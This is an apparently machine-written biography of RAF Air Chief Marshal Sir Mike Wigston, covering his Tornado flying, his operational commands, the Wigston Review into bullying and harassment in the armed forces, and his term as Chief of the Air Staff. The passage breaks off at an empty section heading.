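# Air Chief Marshal Sir Mike Wigston: his career from Tornado pilot to head of the Royal Air Force

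## Tornado pilot and operational commander, 1986 to 2013

Air Chief Marshal Sir Mike Wigston, a former Royal Air Force (RAF) officer, was Chief of the Air Staff, the professional head of the service, from 26 July 2019 to 2 June 2023. He joined as a university cadet in 1986, flew the Tornado ground-attack jet and later commanded a Tornado squadron. By the end of 2012 he had also held operational posts in Qatar, Iraq and Afghanistan, directing or supporting other people's flying.

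### The post and the ranks

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) lists the duties of the Chief of the Air Staff beside its official biography, *Air Chief Marshal Mike Wigston CBE ADC*. The holder is a four-star officer who answers to the defence secretary for the RAF's fighting effectiveness, efficiency and morale. He reports through the Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of all the armed forces. Most of his job is to build and maintain an air force that the Chief of the Defence Staff can use, by managing the RAF's budget, keeping up professional standards and welfare, and advising on what equipment the country needs. On operations, he advises on how to use the RAF and may go directly to the defence secretary or the prime minister. When Wigston took over, the command had 35,000 regular and reserve personnel and 5,000 civil servants (RAF, 2019).

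In the RAF, a wing commander normally leads a squadron, and squadron leaders command the flights within it. Group captains command air stations and deployed wings, and officers of "air" rank, from air commodore upwards, fill the senior command and headquarters posts. Most of the dates below come from the London Gazette, the official journal in which the government announces promotions. It is the source for Wigston's promotions to squadron leader (The London Gazette, 2000) and air marshal (The London Gazette, 2018).

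| Rank, junior to senior | When Wigston reached it | Main work in that rank |
|---|---|---|
| Acting pilot officer | 23 October 1986 | University cadet |
| Pilot officer | 15 July 1989 | Training |
| Flying officer | 15 January 1990 | Training |
| Flight lieutenant | 15 January 1992 | Tornado pilot |
| Squadron leader | 1 January 2000 | Between his first tours and squadron command |
| Wing commander | 1 July 2003 | Command of 12 Squadron |
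| Group captain | By early March 2008 | Command of 903 Expeditionary Air Wing |
| Air commodore | About 2011 | Afghanistan, then the Tornado Force |
| Air vice-marshal | 20 January 2015 | Cyprus |
| Air marshal | 20 August 2018 | Deputy Commander Capability |
| Air chief marshal | 26 July 2019 | Chief of the Air Staff |

### Oxford, the Tornado and the no-fly zones

Wigston read engineering science at Oriel College, Oxford, on a university cadetship, which gave students an RAF commission and sponsorship during their degrees. His promotion to pilot officer in July 1989 fits the end of a three-year course. Flying training took up most of the next three years, and he finished it on the Tornado GR1 in 1992. Near the end of his career, he told Solanki and Ram in an interview for the newspaper *Eastern Eye* that he had wanted to fly fast jets since he was six or seven.

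The Tornado was a twin-engined jet that Britain, West Germany and Italy developed together. Its wings swept back for high speed, and it carried a pilot and a navigator, who worked the radar and weapons. The GR1, the RAF's original ground-attack version, entered service in the early 1980s and was intended for a war in central Europe. Its crews trained to fly fast and very low, at night and in cloud, to avoid Soviet radar and hit airfields and other targets behind the front.

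Air Commodore Alistair Byford flew the Tornado for more than 4,000 hours in the strike, attack and reconnaissance roles, according to his biographical note in *Operation Granby and the Dawn of Precision in the Royal Air Force*. In RAF usage, "strike" meant nuclear weapons and "attack" meant conventional ones. The Gulf War of 1991 pushed the Tornado force towards medium-level flying. Crews began the war at low level and then moved up, a change that a navigator of 31 Squadron describes in the RAF Museum's *Recorded interview with Squadron Leader Adam Robinson* (2017). The GR4, an upgrade that reached the squadrons from the late 1990s, suited medium-level flying. It had satellite navigation and an infrared sensor, and could carry a wider range of guided weapons. The RAF flew it until 2019.

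Wigston served on three Tornado squadrons. He began with II (Army Co-operation), which specialised in reconnaissance, then moved to 14 and 31 before a second tour with II(AC). Both 14 and 31 had been nuclear-capable bomber squadrons at Brüggen in Germany. In the RAF Museum's *Recorded interview with Squadron Leader Michael John William Napier* (2015), Napier recalls 14 Squadron in the late Cold War, when it had nuclear weapons and crews on standing alert. He returned after the Gulf War as a flight commander and patrolled the no-fly zones over Iraq. Wigston reached the front line after this shift from nuclear alert to patrols, so his early operational experience was of Iraq.

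The United States, Britain and France set up two such zones, a northern one in 1991 to protect the Kurds from Saddam Hussein's forces and a southern one in 1992 to protect the Shia population. Both lasted until the invasion of 2003, although France dropped out in the 1990s. The coalition banned Iraqi military aircraft from the zones and could enforce the ban only by keeping its own aircraft overhead. Fighters watched for Iraqi jets, while ground-attack aircraft such as the Tornado photographed troops and air-defence sites and carried bombs in case a radar or missile battery threatened a patrol. Iraqi pilots seldom challenged the patrols. Most of the danger came from gunners and missile crews on the ground, who began to fire far more often after December 1998.

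Wigston told Solanki and Ram that much of his operational flying was of this kind. Speaking in general terms some twenty-five years later, he recalled "missiles and attempts to shoot us down" and called the experience his grounding as a pilot. The official biography confirms the deployments, but the public record contains no count of his patrols and does not link him to any particular attack.

### Command of 12 (Bomber) Squadron

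Wigston's first command was 12 Squadron, probably from 2005 to 2007. Forces News, in *Who Is The New Chief Of The Air Staff?* (2019), put him in charge of the squadron in 2000. That is very unlikely, because the Gazette shows that he became a squadron leader only on 1 January of that year, one rank too junior for the post. The Gazette entry gives his service number as 5205677M, which also appears beside his name in the notice of his later CBE. He became a wing commander in July 2003 and took a master's degree in defence studies at King's College London in 2004, which fits the later dates for his command.

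Wigston commanded 12 (Bomber) Squadron, which flew the Tornado GR4 from Lossiemouth in north-east Scotland. A squadron commander flies and is also responsible for every crew's training and the unit's readiness for war. Wigston took the squadron to Iraq for two operational tours. Since his first patrols there, Saddam Hussein's fall had ended the no-fly zones, and British and American troops were now fighting insurgents. RAF Tornados supported those troops with reconnaissance and, where necessary, weapons.

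Between or around the two tours, the squadron went to Canada, Malaysia and the United States for what the official biography calls large force exercises. In these exercises, dozens of aircraft of different kinds, often from several air forces, fly together against a mock enemy with its own fighters and missile defences. The best known is Red Flag in Nevada, which both of the RAF Museum's interviewees describe. Part of their value to a squadron commander is the chance to lead a mixed formation, which a single squadron cannot practise alone at home. The biography is the only source for the two tours and the exercises, and it does not name the exercises. But the MOD is a good authority on its own officers' postings, and nothing contradicts it here.

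### Qatar and Basra

Wigston's next posts took him further from the cockpit. At Al Udeid, a large air base in Qatar, he was Chief of Combat Operations in the Combined Air and Space Operations Centre, the American-led headquarters that directed coalition aircraft across the region. In such a centre, planners draw up a daily schedule, the air tasking order, which gives each aircraft its time, place and job. The combat operations staff run the schedule on the day and rewrite much of it when troops come under fire, a tanker aircraft breaks down or a sandstorm closes an airfield. Their chief decides, or advises the commander, which aircraft to divert and which task to delay. While a pilot has one aircraft and crew to think about, the operations staff must judge the whole day's flying from screens and reports.

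The posting has no published dates. Forces News describes Al Udeid as the base from which the coalition against the so-called Islamic State directs its operations. That was accurate in 2019, but the campaign began only in 2014, and Wigston's other appointments fill the period from 2013 onwards, so he must have served there during the earlier wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

He next commanded 903 Expeditionary Air Wing, an RAF formation that ran air operations from a deployed base at Basra's international airport in southern Iraq, by then the main British base in the country. Running an airfield in a war zone takes drivers, engineers, air traffic controllers, firefighters and soldiers. The RAF's own soldiers, the gunners of the RAF Regiment, patrolled the land around the runway to keep rocket teams away.

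On 29 February 2008, rockets hit the base at Basra and killed Sergeant Duane Barwood of the wing, according to the MOD's *Operations in Iraq*. Barwood, who was 41, ran the airfield's motor transport and had recently earned a commendation for bravery after an earlier rocket attack. He was the 175th member of the British forces to die in Iraq since March 2003. In the Oxford Times' *Brize airman killed in Iraq*, Group Captain Mike Wigston, the wing's commander, remembered Barwood's "mischievous delight" in solving the odd technical problems that arose at Basra. A Reuters report in the NZ Herald also identified Wigston as the wing's commander.

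These reports place Wigston and the wing at Basra in early 2008, and they nearly settle the date he took command. Forces News dated his takeover to 2008 but placed it in Afghanistan, an understandable mistake because RAF wings keep their numbers when they move. A former commander, writing for the RAF, listed Burma, Singapore, Basra, Bastion and Akrotiri among the places where 903 has served. Naval helicopters were flying as part of the wing from Bastion, the British base in southern Afghanistan, by the end of 2011, according to the MOD's *Afghanistan operational air update 31 December*.

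Some accounts date this command to 2007 and others to 2008, and both may be right. Wigston told Solanki and Ram that he helped rebuild Basra's airport and get Iraqi pilgrims to Mecca for the Hajj. The Hajj closest to the rocket attack was in December 2007. If he meant that one, his tour ran from 2007 into 2008.

### Air operations in Afghanistan

Wigston next held staff jobs at the MOD, including one in its Operations Directorate. He was then Director Air Operations at the headquarters of ISAF Joint Command in Kabul from November 2011 to November 2012 (Stevenson, 2013, *ISAF withdrawal prompts Afghan air power changes*). ISAF, the International Security Assistance Force, was the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan, and the Joint Command ran its campaign from day to day.

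Air Commodore Dave Best, who held the job during 2011, gives the fullest description of it in *Airpower and Afghanistan*. He explained that the director oversaw daily coalition air operations throughout the country and made sure that air specialists helped plan major ground operations. All the coalition's fast jets worked from one central tasking system, whichever country owned them. The aim was to have an aircraft above any troops in contact with the enemy within minutes, at any hour.

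Much of the skill lay in matching the aircraft to the need. A Reaper drone could stay up for many hours, but it was slow to cross the country, carried few weapons and coped badly with weather. A fast jet could arrive quickly with a wider choice of weapons but had to leave sooner. "I didn't care whether the pilot was in the aircraft," Best wrote. A jet could sometimes calm a confused situation on the ground just by arriving, without using its weapons.

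Aircraft were also needed for transport. All 49 nations in the coalition brought their troops in by air, and mountains and roadside bombs made flying the practical way to move around once there. There were never enough helicopters. Military aircraft shared the sky with contractors and a growing number of airliners, some of whose crews lacked access to the classified airspace plans. Controllers sometimes had to clear a block of air quickly so that artillery or aircraft could fire through it.

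Best was writing about his own year, but the war was much the same when Wigston took over in November 2011. The MOD's *Afghanistan operational air update 13 November* (2011) reports that the commander of 31 Squadron handed the Tornado detachment to the commander of 12 Squadron on 13 November, after a four-month tour and more than 1,800 flying hours. Wigston had served in both squadrons, and he now worked in the headquarters that decided where such aircraft should go.

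Wigston told Solanki and Ram that his job also included assessing claims that coalition action had killed or injured civilians, and that he visited Afghan communities to find out whether there had been mistakes. He accused the Taliban of hiding behind civilians and said the work had made the tragedy of the war clear to him. Best's article does not cover this part of the job, so this description relies on Wigston's memory alone.

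The other long task was preparing for departure. The coalition planned to hand over security by the end of 2014, but Best did not expect the Afghan air force to mature before 2016, and even then it would mostly move people and supplies, with only a light attack capability. He concluded that ISAF should train Afghan soldiers to fight with what they would have, which meant more artillery and human informants and fewer aircraft. Wigston, who told Solanki and Ram that he had helped to build up the Afghan air force, made a similar argument at a meeting at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London in February 2013. Stevenson reported him as saying that aerial surveillance would continue until the withdrawal, but that keeping it going afterwards was not a primary concern for the Afghan military.

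### The CBE and the Tornado Force

On 22 March 2013 the Queen appointed Wigston a Commander of the Order of the British Empire (CBE), the grade just below a knighthood. The notice in The London Gazette's *Honours and Awards* (2013) recognises "gallant and distinguished services in Afghanistan" between 1 April and 30 September 2012, the middle part of his year in Kabul. The *Operational Honours and Awards List* (2013), published the same day, named 118 members of the armed forces, and Wigston's was the only CBE for Afghanistan. The notice does not describe what he did, so the award is evidence of how his superiors rated his service but cannot be tied to any one operation.

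By then he was back in Britain. In 2013 he served briefly as Tornado Force Commander, responsible for the RAF's Tornado squadrons, twenty-one years after finishing his training on the aircraft. He left later that year to work for the Chief of the Defence Staff.

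## Senior posts in London and Cyprus, and the review of behaviour in the forces, 2013 to 2019

After he left the Tornado Force, Wigston spent six years in jobs that had little to do with flying. He ran the private office of the head of the armed forces, governed the two British base areas in Cyprus and helped to manage the RAF from its headquarters. In the last months before he became head of the RAF, he also led the inquiry into bullying, harassment and sexual offences in the armed forces, known as the Wigston Review.

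### Principal Staff Officer, 2013 to 2015

Wigston was Principal Staff Officer to the Chief of the Defence Staff, serving first General Lord Richards and, from July 2013, General Lord Houghton, according to the Royal Air Force's *Chief of Air Staff appointment announced*. The Principal Staff Officer heads the chief's private office, decides which papers the chief needs to see, makes sure advice from the three services and civil servants arrives before meetings with ministers, and follows up on decisions afterwards.

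While Wigston held the job, the House of Commons voted down military action in Syria in August 2013. In the autumn of 2014, the RAF began bombing Islamic State in Iraq as British combat operations in Afghanistan came to an end. His advice on these matters is not on the public record.

### Cyprus, 2015 to 2017

In January 2015 he took over two linked jobs in Cyprus, one civil and one military. When the island became independent in 1960, Britain kept two areas on the south coast, Akrotiri and Dhekelia, as sovereign territory for its bases. They cover about 99 square miles, and thousands of Cypriots live and farm there. They have their own laws, court and police. Their Administrator has similar powers to the governor of a British overseas territory, but is a serving officer and answers to the MOD, because Britain keeps the land for military use.

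In October 2015 more than a hundred refugees landed by boat at Akrotiri, and Wigston's civil administration had to house them and deal with their asylum claims.

As Commander British Forces Cyprus, he also led the permanent garrison, which included infantry battalions, a helicopter squadron and the RAF station at Akrotiri. The RAF was using Akrotiri for its largest air campaign of those years, Operation Shader, against Islamic State. Tornados based there had been attacking targets in Iraq since September 2014. On 2 December 2015 the Commons approved strikes in Syria, and within hours Tornados from Akrotiri bombed an oilfield there. Typhoon fighters soon joined them.

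Wigston's garrison kept the airfield running and secure for that campaign, but he did not command it. According to his official biography, *Air Chief Marshal Mike Wigston CBE ADC*, his authority covered only British forces "based permanently in Cyprus". The visiting squadrons belonged to 903 Expeditionary Air Wing, which he had commanded at Basra, and took their orders through a separate chain of command that led to the Permanent Joint Headquarters near London.

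### Assistant Chief and Deputy Commander, 2017 to 2019

Wigston returned to London as Assistant Chief of the Air Staff. The RAF later dated this appointment to 2016, but it had earlier announced it for March 2017, which matches the usual account of a two-year tour in Cyprus. The Assistant Chief works in the MOD, looking after the RAF's strategy and checking that its plans for aircraft, people and money fit together.

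In this post he also oversaw RAF100, the programme for the RAF's centenary. Britain had formed the RAF on 1 April 1918 by merging the flying arms of the Army and the Navy. The main centenary event, in London on 10 July 2018, included a service at Westminster Abbey, a parade and a flypast of about a hundred aircraft over Buckingham Palace.

In August 2018 Wigston became Deputy Commander Capability at Air Command, the RAF's headquarters at High Wycombe. In military usage, "capability" means everything a force needs to do a task, so he was responsible for planning and delivering the RAF's people, equipment, infrastructure and training together. Rich Knighton, who would succeed him as Chief of the Air Staff, later held a version of the same post.

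### The Wigston Review

On 10 April 2019 the defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, ordered an urgent report on what the MOD called inappropriate behaviour, after repeated incidents involving serving members of the forces. Wigston, who was due to take over the RAF that summer, had until mid-May to deliver it. The MOD published the *Wigston Review into inappropriate behaviours* (2019) on 15 July.

His definition covered sexual offences, bullying, harassment, discrimination and any other breach of law or service standards that harmed people, teams or the forces' reputation. A team from across the MOD studied attitude surveys, complaints data, court martial figures and academic research, and looked at how other armed forces and private companies dealt with the same problem. It also held more than 40 meetings and exchanges with outside bodies and staff networks, including service charities, victim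 support groups and the Service Complaints Ombudsman, who oversees the forces' grievance system.

The team did not collect testimony from many victims. Wigston acknowledged that the deadline had left no time for gathering evidence in depth or for expert analysis, and that later work might contradict some of his conclusions. The MOD had no single set of figures, and it did not automatically receive full information on service personnel whose cases went to civilian courts. He judged the level of bad behaviour "unacceptable" but could not quantify it.

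The figures he did have showed that few people made formal complaints. In the forces' attitude survey of 2018, 12% of respondents said they had experienced bullying, harassment or discrimination in the previous year, but only 6% of those had complained formally. Of those who had not, 63% did not believe that anything would happen and 50% feared for their careers. The same proportion of the MOD's civil servants, 12%, said they had experienced bullying and harassment, but 41% of them said they had reported it.

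| Evidence in the review | Figure for 2018 |
|---|---|
| Formal complaints the services accepted for investigation | 763, of which 190 concerned bullying, harassment or discrimination |
| Women's share of the forces, and of accepted complaints | 11% and 23% |
| Ethnic minority share of the forces, and of accepted complaints | 7% and 13% |
| Complaints closed within 24 weeks | 50%, against a target of 90% |
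| Average time to resolve a bullying, harassment or discrimination complaint | 53 weeks |
| Service police investigations into sexual offences | 153 |
| Defendants found guilty of sexual offences at court martial | 21, on 30 charges |

Wigston compared the forces with private companies. He put the 190 complaints at less than 0.1% of the forces' strength, while in private companies complaints of this kind typically equal about 1% of the workforce each year. The comparison is rough, because between a quarter and two-fifths of the companies' complaints are anonymous and the forces had no anonymous route. But even without the anonymous complaints, the companies' rate would be at least six times as high. An Army survey helps to explain the gap. Three-quarters of those who had formally complained about sexual behaviour said they had suffered for doing so.

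Most of the outside bodies thought the forces had greatly improved and that good behaviour was the norm. Others were harsher, and one blamed a "pack mentality" among the white, middle-aged men in senior positions. Wigston listed the conditions in which bad behaviour tends to start: close-knit units that think of themselves as elite, few women, wide gaps in age and rank, slack supervision after long operations, and alcohol.

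He made 36 recommendations, most of them about prevention. They included better data, regular discussion of behaviour at board level, and training people how to step in when they witness abuse. For those who had suffered it, he proposed a helpline, anonymous reporting and professional mediation.

The boldest proposal was a Defence Authority, a central body of 30 to 50 people outside the command of the Navy, Army and RAF. It would set policy, hold all the data and investigate the most serious complaints, so that victims would no longer have to rely on the commanders of the unit where the abuse took place. Commanders and the services would keep the minor cases and settle doubtful ones with the Authority. A second, quicker procedure would handle grievances about pay and careers, which made up most of the workload. Wigston took the idea of the Authority from Canada, Australia and the United States,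 and warned that, judging by their experience, measurable change would take five to ten years.

Williamson had left office by the time the report appeared. His successor, Penny Mordaunt, accepted all 36 recommendations. Nicola Williams, the Service Complaints Ombudsman for the Armed Forces, welcomed them in her *Report on Inappropriate Behaviours* (2019). She thought that the Defence Authority would make the biggest difference. She also thought that Wigston had done an "exemplary job" in the time available, but was less pleased that he had found problems she had been reporting for years.

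### What came of it

A year later the next defence secretary, Ben Wallace, asked Danuta Gray to check on progress. In *Unacceptable behaviours* (2020), Gray judged the progress good overall, but reported that the work had started slowly because it was unclear who was responsible and who would pay. It had then stopped for three months during the Covid-19 pandemic, before picking up from the summer of 2020. The MOD opened a helpline for all staff, which took 72 calls in its first month, and more than 10,000 people completed an online course for bystanders within about three months.

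Gray's findings were critical, although she sat on the MOD's board as a non-executive director and the team in charge of carrying out the recommendations provided her secretariat. In an online survey of 1,065 staff, 31% had never heard of the Wigston Review. Of those who knew of a recent incident, 63% thought the organisation had failed to deal with it effectively. She also heard repeated accounts of offenders who had moved on or been promoted instead of punished.

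The MOD had changed its plans for the Defence Authority. It added 19 posts to its central diversity team and created a new directorate, which Gray thought would in effect do the Authority's job. But it had no plans for a central team to handle serious complaints or for a two-tier system, and she marked both recommendations "not implemented". The government had accepted all 36 recommendations, but this committed it to less than it seemed to, because in two of them Wigston had only asked the MOD to consider changes in the law. Gray's table counts both as "implemented" because the MOD had considered the changes, although it decided against them.

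The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded in *Protecting those who protect us*, published in July 2021 after an inquiry led by Sarah Atherton, that the MOD had not fulfilled the recommendation for a Defence Authority and must do so. The new directorate did not handle serious complaints, which stayed within the individual services even after the MOD's other reforms. Graham House, a retired wing commander who had pursued a rape allegation although his superiors did not want him to, told the committee, "We cannot even implement our own review of ourselves." The Centre for Military Justice, in *Just another 300 years to go*, called the Authority the review's key recommendation and said that the MOD had repeatedly rejected such ideas.

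The MPs had reason to be impatient. In the 2021 attitude survey, 11% of regular personnel reported bullying, harassment or discrimination, almost the same as in 2018, and 89% of those had not complained. According to the House of Commons Defence Committee, the RAF, which Wigston now led, closed 65% of its complaints within 24 weeks in 2018, 52% in 2019 and 49% in 2020. The pandemic explains some of the delay in 2020, but the decline had begun before it.

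More substantial reform came in 2022, when the MOD removed the direct chain of command from serious behavioural complaints, added more independent investigators and decision-makers, and introduced mandatory discharge for anyone convicted of a sexual offence. Wallace (2022), in *Update on Government the Response to Protecting Those Who Protect Us*, thanked Wigston by name for a review that helped speed up change. A joint team for the most serious complaints took longer. The MOD committed to one in its *Service Complaints Ombudsman for the Armed Forces Annual Report 2024* (2025), and the team was operating by April 2026, nearly seven years after Wigston had proposed something very similar. By then, an independent Armed Forces Commissioner with wider powers than the Ombudsman was also in post.

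It is harder to establish whether service personnel trust the system more. At the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Women in the Armed Forces* (2026) hearing that month, an MOD director said that complaints had risen by about 74% in three years and presented this as a sign of confidence. That is plausible, and Gray had warned in 2020 that success might at first look like bad news. But neither the director nor the minister beside her could show that people who complained were more satisfied with the outcome. The committee's chair pointed out that 86% of victims in the 2025 survey had not complained. The share who do complain has risen from 6% to 14% in these surveys since 2018, a real gain from a very low base. The RAF Families Federation had asked the government to reconsider an independent defence authority, but the minister saw no immediate need for one.

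Wigston can take credit for the review's diagnosis, which critics of the MOD still cite, and for a design that the government has since adopted in part. Ministers and officials were mostly responsible for the delays, since the central recommendations were theirs to carry out. As head of the RAF, he shared responsibility for his own service, and its record on handling complaints quickly got worse in his first full year.

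### Selection and handover

Williamson announced Wigston's appointment as Chief of the Air Staff in December 2018, with the Queen's approval, as one of four changes at the top of the forces. Vice Admiral Tony Radakin would lead the Navy, Vice Admiral Tim Fraser would become Vice Chief of the Defence Staff, and Lieutenant General Patrick Sanders would take over Joint Forces Command. Williamson called them "forward-looking and keen to modernise", according to the Royal Air Force announcement.

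Wigston took over as head of the RAF on 26 July 2019, eleven days after the review came out. He succeeded Air Chief Marshal Sir Stephen Hillier, who had been chief for three years and had served for 39. At the ceremony, outside College Hall at the RAF's college in Cranwell, Lincolnshire, more than 400 guests watched a parade and a flypast by two F-35s, the RAF's newest fighters. Hillier handed Wigston the chief's sword, whose blade carries the name of each chief and the year he took office. The RAF reported Wigston as saying that the air force he had joined in 1986 was "very different to the one I'm now privileged to command". In the first seven months of 2019, RAF personnel had supported 32 operations and deployed to 33 countries.

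## Running the Royal Air Force, 2019 to 2023: operations, aircraft and new technology

While Wigston was chief, ministers decided where to send the RAF, and the Permanent Joint Headquarters commanded it once it arrived. After he left, he told the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vets former officials' new jobs, that his role had been operational, overseeing the delivery of defence policy to meet the objectives of the Chief of the Defence Staff, according to the committee's *Advice Letter*.

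As chief, he was also an aide-de-camp to Queen Elizabeth II and later to King Charles III, an honorary appointment whose holders attend the monarch on ceremonial occasions and put ADC after their names. In the 2020 Birthday Honours, the Queen made him a Knight Commander of the Order of the Bath (KCB). This is the second rank of an order given mostly to senior officers and civil servants, and it carries the title "Sir".

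### Operations

The Covid-19 pandemic reached Britain about eight months into his term. RAF transport aircraft carried vaccines, patients and essential staff, as Andy Netherwood, a former Hercules commander, told MPs for the Defence Committee's *Aviation Procurement* (2023). The RAF's *InsideAir EP*, a podcast notice from the end of his term, lists Operation Rescript, the forces' support for the civil authorities at home, alongside Kabul and Ukraine among the main events of his four years.

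Wigston told the Defence Committee that the pandemic also helped the RAF keep and regain aircrew, because there were few airline jobs. About 100 former aircrew returned, and another 100 pilots stayed who would otherwise have left (*Work of the Chief of the Air Staff*, 2023). This later made it harder for trainees to find places.

In August 2021 the Taliban took Kabul and Britain began an evacuation, Operation Pitting. Vice Admiral Sir Ben Key, the Chief of Joint Operations, led it, according to Forces News' *Final British troops leave Afghanistan after 20-year campaign*. It brought out more than 15,000 people in just over a fortnight, on about 100 flights according to Forces News' *Operation Pitting*. In *Chief of the Air Staff* (2021), a speech at a London arms fair that September, Wigston said the RAF had made 84 flights out of Kabul, with up to five C-17s, three Voyagers, two Atlases and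 two Hercules in use on any one day. He called the evacuation the RAF's largest airlift since Berlin in 1948. One C-17 carried 439 passengers, according to the RAF.

The airlift also left behind 1,500 Afghan staff whom Britain had called to the airport. Forces News' *Op Pitting* reported that the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee had concluded that the withdrawal was a "disaster" and a "betrayal" of Britain's allies. Wigston agreed in part, telling Solanki and Ram that much of the withdrawal was unplanned. He said the airlift had taken out as many people as the crews could manage, and called it a success only "in that narrow regard".

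The RAF continued to fly Typhoons and Reaper drones against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria throughout his term. In February 2023 he told the Defence Committee that the force of ten Reapers had taken 1,400 enemy fighters "off the battlefield" in eight years. About half of that period was before he became chief, and he did not break the figure down by year.

In the year after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Typhoons flew more than 500 sorties for NATO between northern Norway and the Mediterranean. Their total flying hours rose only slightly, to about 21,000, but their operational hours almost doubled. Rivet Joint, an aircraft that collects electronic intelligence, flew more than 150 missions, some of them in Ukrainian airspace before the invasion. RAF transports took weapons towards the border, and the RAF helped adapt air-to-air missiles so that Ukraine could fire them from the ground.

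Ministers decided what to give Ukraine. When MPs asked Wigston about sending fast jets, he referred them to what the prime minister and the defence secretary had said the day before, and said his own priority was ground-based air defence. The RAF itself decided to move resources from the unit that trains new Typhoon pilots to the front-line squadrons, in case the war spread.

The RAF made a similar choice over the F-35. Wigston said it had deliberately paused the growth of the force, in both pilots and engineers, to make a 2021 voyage to the Pacific a success. F-35s of 617 Squadron sailed aboard the carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth, alongside American jets. That November, one of the British jets fell into the sea after a cover in its air intake cut its power on take-off. By February 2023 Britain had 29 F-35s and was about to have 34 trained pilots.

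In April 2023, as fighting spread through Khartoum, RAF Hercules and Atlas aircraft flew more than 2,000 people out of Sudan in the last large evacuation of Wigston's term. King's College London's *Air Chief Marshal Sir Mike Wigston joins the Freeman Air and Space Institute* (2024) mentions both this evacuation and the one from Kabul in its summary of his term.

### The 2021 defence review

In November 2020 the prime minister announced an extra £24.1 billion for defence over four years, but the defence review of March 2021 still took aircraft away from the RAF. The table draws on the Defence Committee's account of the changes.

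| Aircraft | Job | Earlier plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-130J Hercules | Transport to short or rough airstrips | 14, serving until 2030 | All to retire by 2023 |
| Typhoon, oldest batch | Fighter | Serve until 2030 | 30 to retire by 2025 |
| E-3D Sentry and E-7 Wedgetail | Airborne radar | Five E-7s to follow the Sentry | Sentry retired in 2021; three E-7s |
| F-35B | Stealth fighter for land and carriers | 138 | More than 48, later set at 74 |

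The MPs objected most strongly to the E-7 cut. An E-7 carries a large radar that scans the sky for hundreds of miles, so that its crew can warn and direct other aircraft. Buying three cost £1.89 billion, while five would have cost an estimated £2.155 billion. The MOD gave up 40% of the aircraft to save 12% of the purchase price, and it still had to pay for all five radars. Lower running costs brought the total saving to more than £700 million, but the committee called the decision the "most perverse" of the review. David Deptula, a retired American general, told the MPs that three aircraft might keep one in the air continuously, but only until one broke down.

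Air Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, then Wigston's deputy for equipment and people, said that ministers had taken the decision. The RAF's analysis had called for five aircraft, and when the committee's chair, Tobias Ellwood, pressed Wigston, he said that five remained the aspiration. But he stood by the choice of three, because he said ministers had weighed it against defence's other needs. He expected the first aircraft in mid-2024 and thought it would be operational within six months. The MOD had to correct the arrival date to the second half of that year. The RAF had received its second aircraft by November 2026.

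The defence secretary also decided to retire the Hercules early, which would save £1.829 billion by 2035. Special forces and the Parachute Regiment valued the Hercules as a small, tough transport. Its replacement, the Atlas, flies further and faster with a bigger load. In 2021 Wigston said that one Atlas could take three Hercules loads into danger; in 2023 he told MPs that it carried twice as much as a Hercules. Critics objected that one large aircraft cannot be in two places at once. The Atlas would also not take on some of the Hercules' specialised jobs, including certain kinds of air drop, until 2025.

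Wigston replied that the RAF could not afford to run two transport fleets well, each with its own crews, training and spare parts. He said that the special forces had been involved when ministers made the decision, and that lobbying from them and the paratroopers "went much quieter" after people saw the Atlas at Kabul. He pointed out that the RAF had brought forward low-level parachuting from the Atlas, from 2028 to 2023. But he admitted that there would be too little tactical airlift for the rest of the decade, and the proposed remedy, about six more Atlases, had no firm funding. According to MOD figures, between 65% and 75% of the existing Atlases were available at the start of each month from October 2022 to April 2023.

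The argument about fighters was over whether better aircraft could make up for having fewer of them. The RAF and Navy had 463 combat aircraft in 1990 and 159 in 2023, and the early Typhoons were to be retired with, on average, almost 60% of their airframe life unused. Wigston said that the much greater capability of modern jets "makes up for the absence of mass", though when asked whether he needed more aeroplanes, he said yes. The MOD added that Russia's greater numbers had not given it control of the air over Ukraine. Their argument is fair for a short campaign in which few aircraft are lost, but it does not address the committee's concern about a long war against an equal, because the RAF had no reserve from which to replace losses. The MPs wanted the MOD to consider putting the old Typhoons into storage.

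### Pilot training

Some of the harshest criticism of Wigston himself concerned pilot training. In 2019 the National Audit Office, which examines government spending, found that fast-jet pilots took an average of 7.1 years to qualify, against a target of 3.9. Wallace, the defence secretary, told Wigston that year to make fixing the Military Flying Training System his first priority. The company Ascent runs this middle stage of training under contract, after which pilots learn to fly a front-line aircraft at an operational conversion unit.

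Three years later Wallace told MPs that training had "gone effectively backwards". Between October 2019 and October 2022, the number of pilots waiting for a place after elementary flying training rose from 40 to 161. The number of fast-jet trainees among them rose from 7 to 51.

Wigston replied in February 2023 that the contracted system was fixed and that the queue was now at the conversion units, later in training. He said that 150 people had been waiting for their first flying course when he became chief, and that fewer than ten were waiting now. He blamed the backlog partly on the 200 pilots who had returned or stayed during the pandemic, and partly on the 2021 cuts, which had removed cockpits that people were already training to fill. The third cause, which he called "of our own making", was the decision to prioritise the Typhoon front line over its conversion unit.

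Mark Francois, a Conservative member of the committee, told him that he had been given one job and had failed to do it. Wigston answered that 94% of front-line pilot posts were filled and that operations had not suffered. He said the RAF had trained about 20 fast-jet pilots a year for the previous three years, but Francois cited a ministerial answer that gave the number for 2021–22 as 10. Wigston then said the exact number was 12 and that the pandemic had delayed courses. He also said that the average training time had fallen to five years. F-35 pilots at RAF Marham had told the MPs that their training took six to ten years, but they had started years earlier, so the two accounts do not conflict.

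His explanation of the backlog is convincing, but the system was not fixed. Fast-jet pilots learn on the Hawk T2 before they reach a conversion unit, and in March 2022 an engine fault limited it to 18 flights a day instead of 55. Wigston said that the system was working, except for the Hawk, but this was a large exception because it affected anyone who wanted to fly a Typhoon. The MOD planned to spend more than £55 million on training 27 pilots in the United States and Italy, and could not recover the money from its contractors.

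The Defence Committee also rejected the idea that the 2021 cuts were an outside shock. It argued that defence reviews regularly change the number of cockpits, and that a training system should be able to cope. It concluded that the RAF's leaders had for too long been "looking in the wrong direction".

Wigston did change how the RAF managed the problem. He put the training group under the deputy commander responsible for front-line flying, so that one officer answered for the whole route from recruit to squadron. Knighton led work on a computer model of about 2,000 pilots and trainees to predict where queues would form. Wigston promised that by mid-2024 nobody would wait more than six months between courses. The Hawk's engine trouble continued after he left. FlightGlobal later reported that the RAF was still sending some students abroad and that Knighton wanted to retire the aircraft before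 the planned date of 2040.

### Space Command, Tempest and net zero

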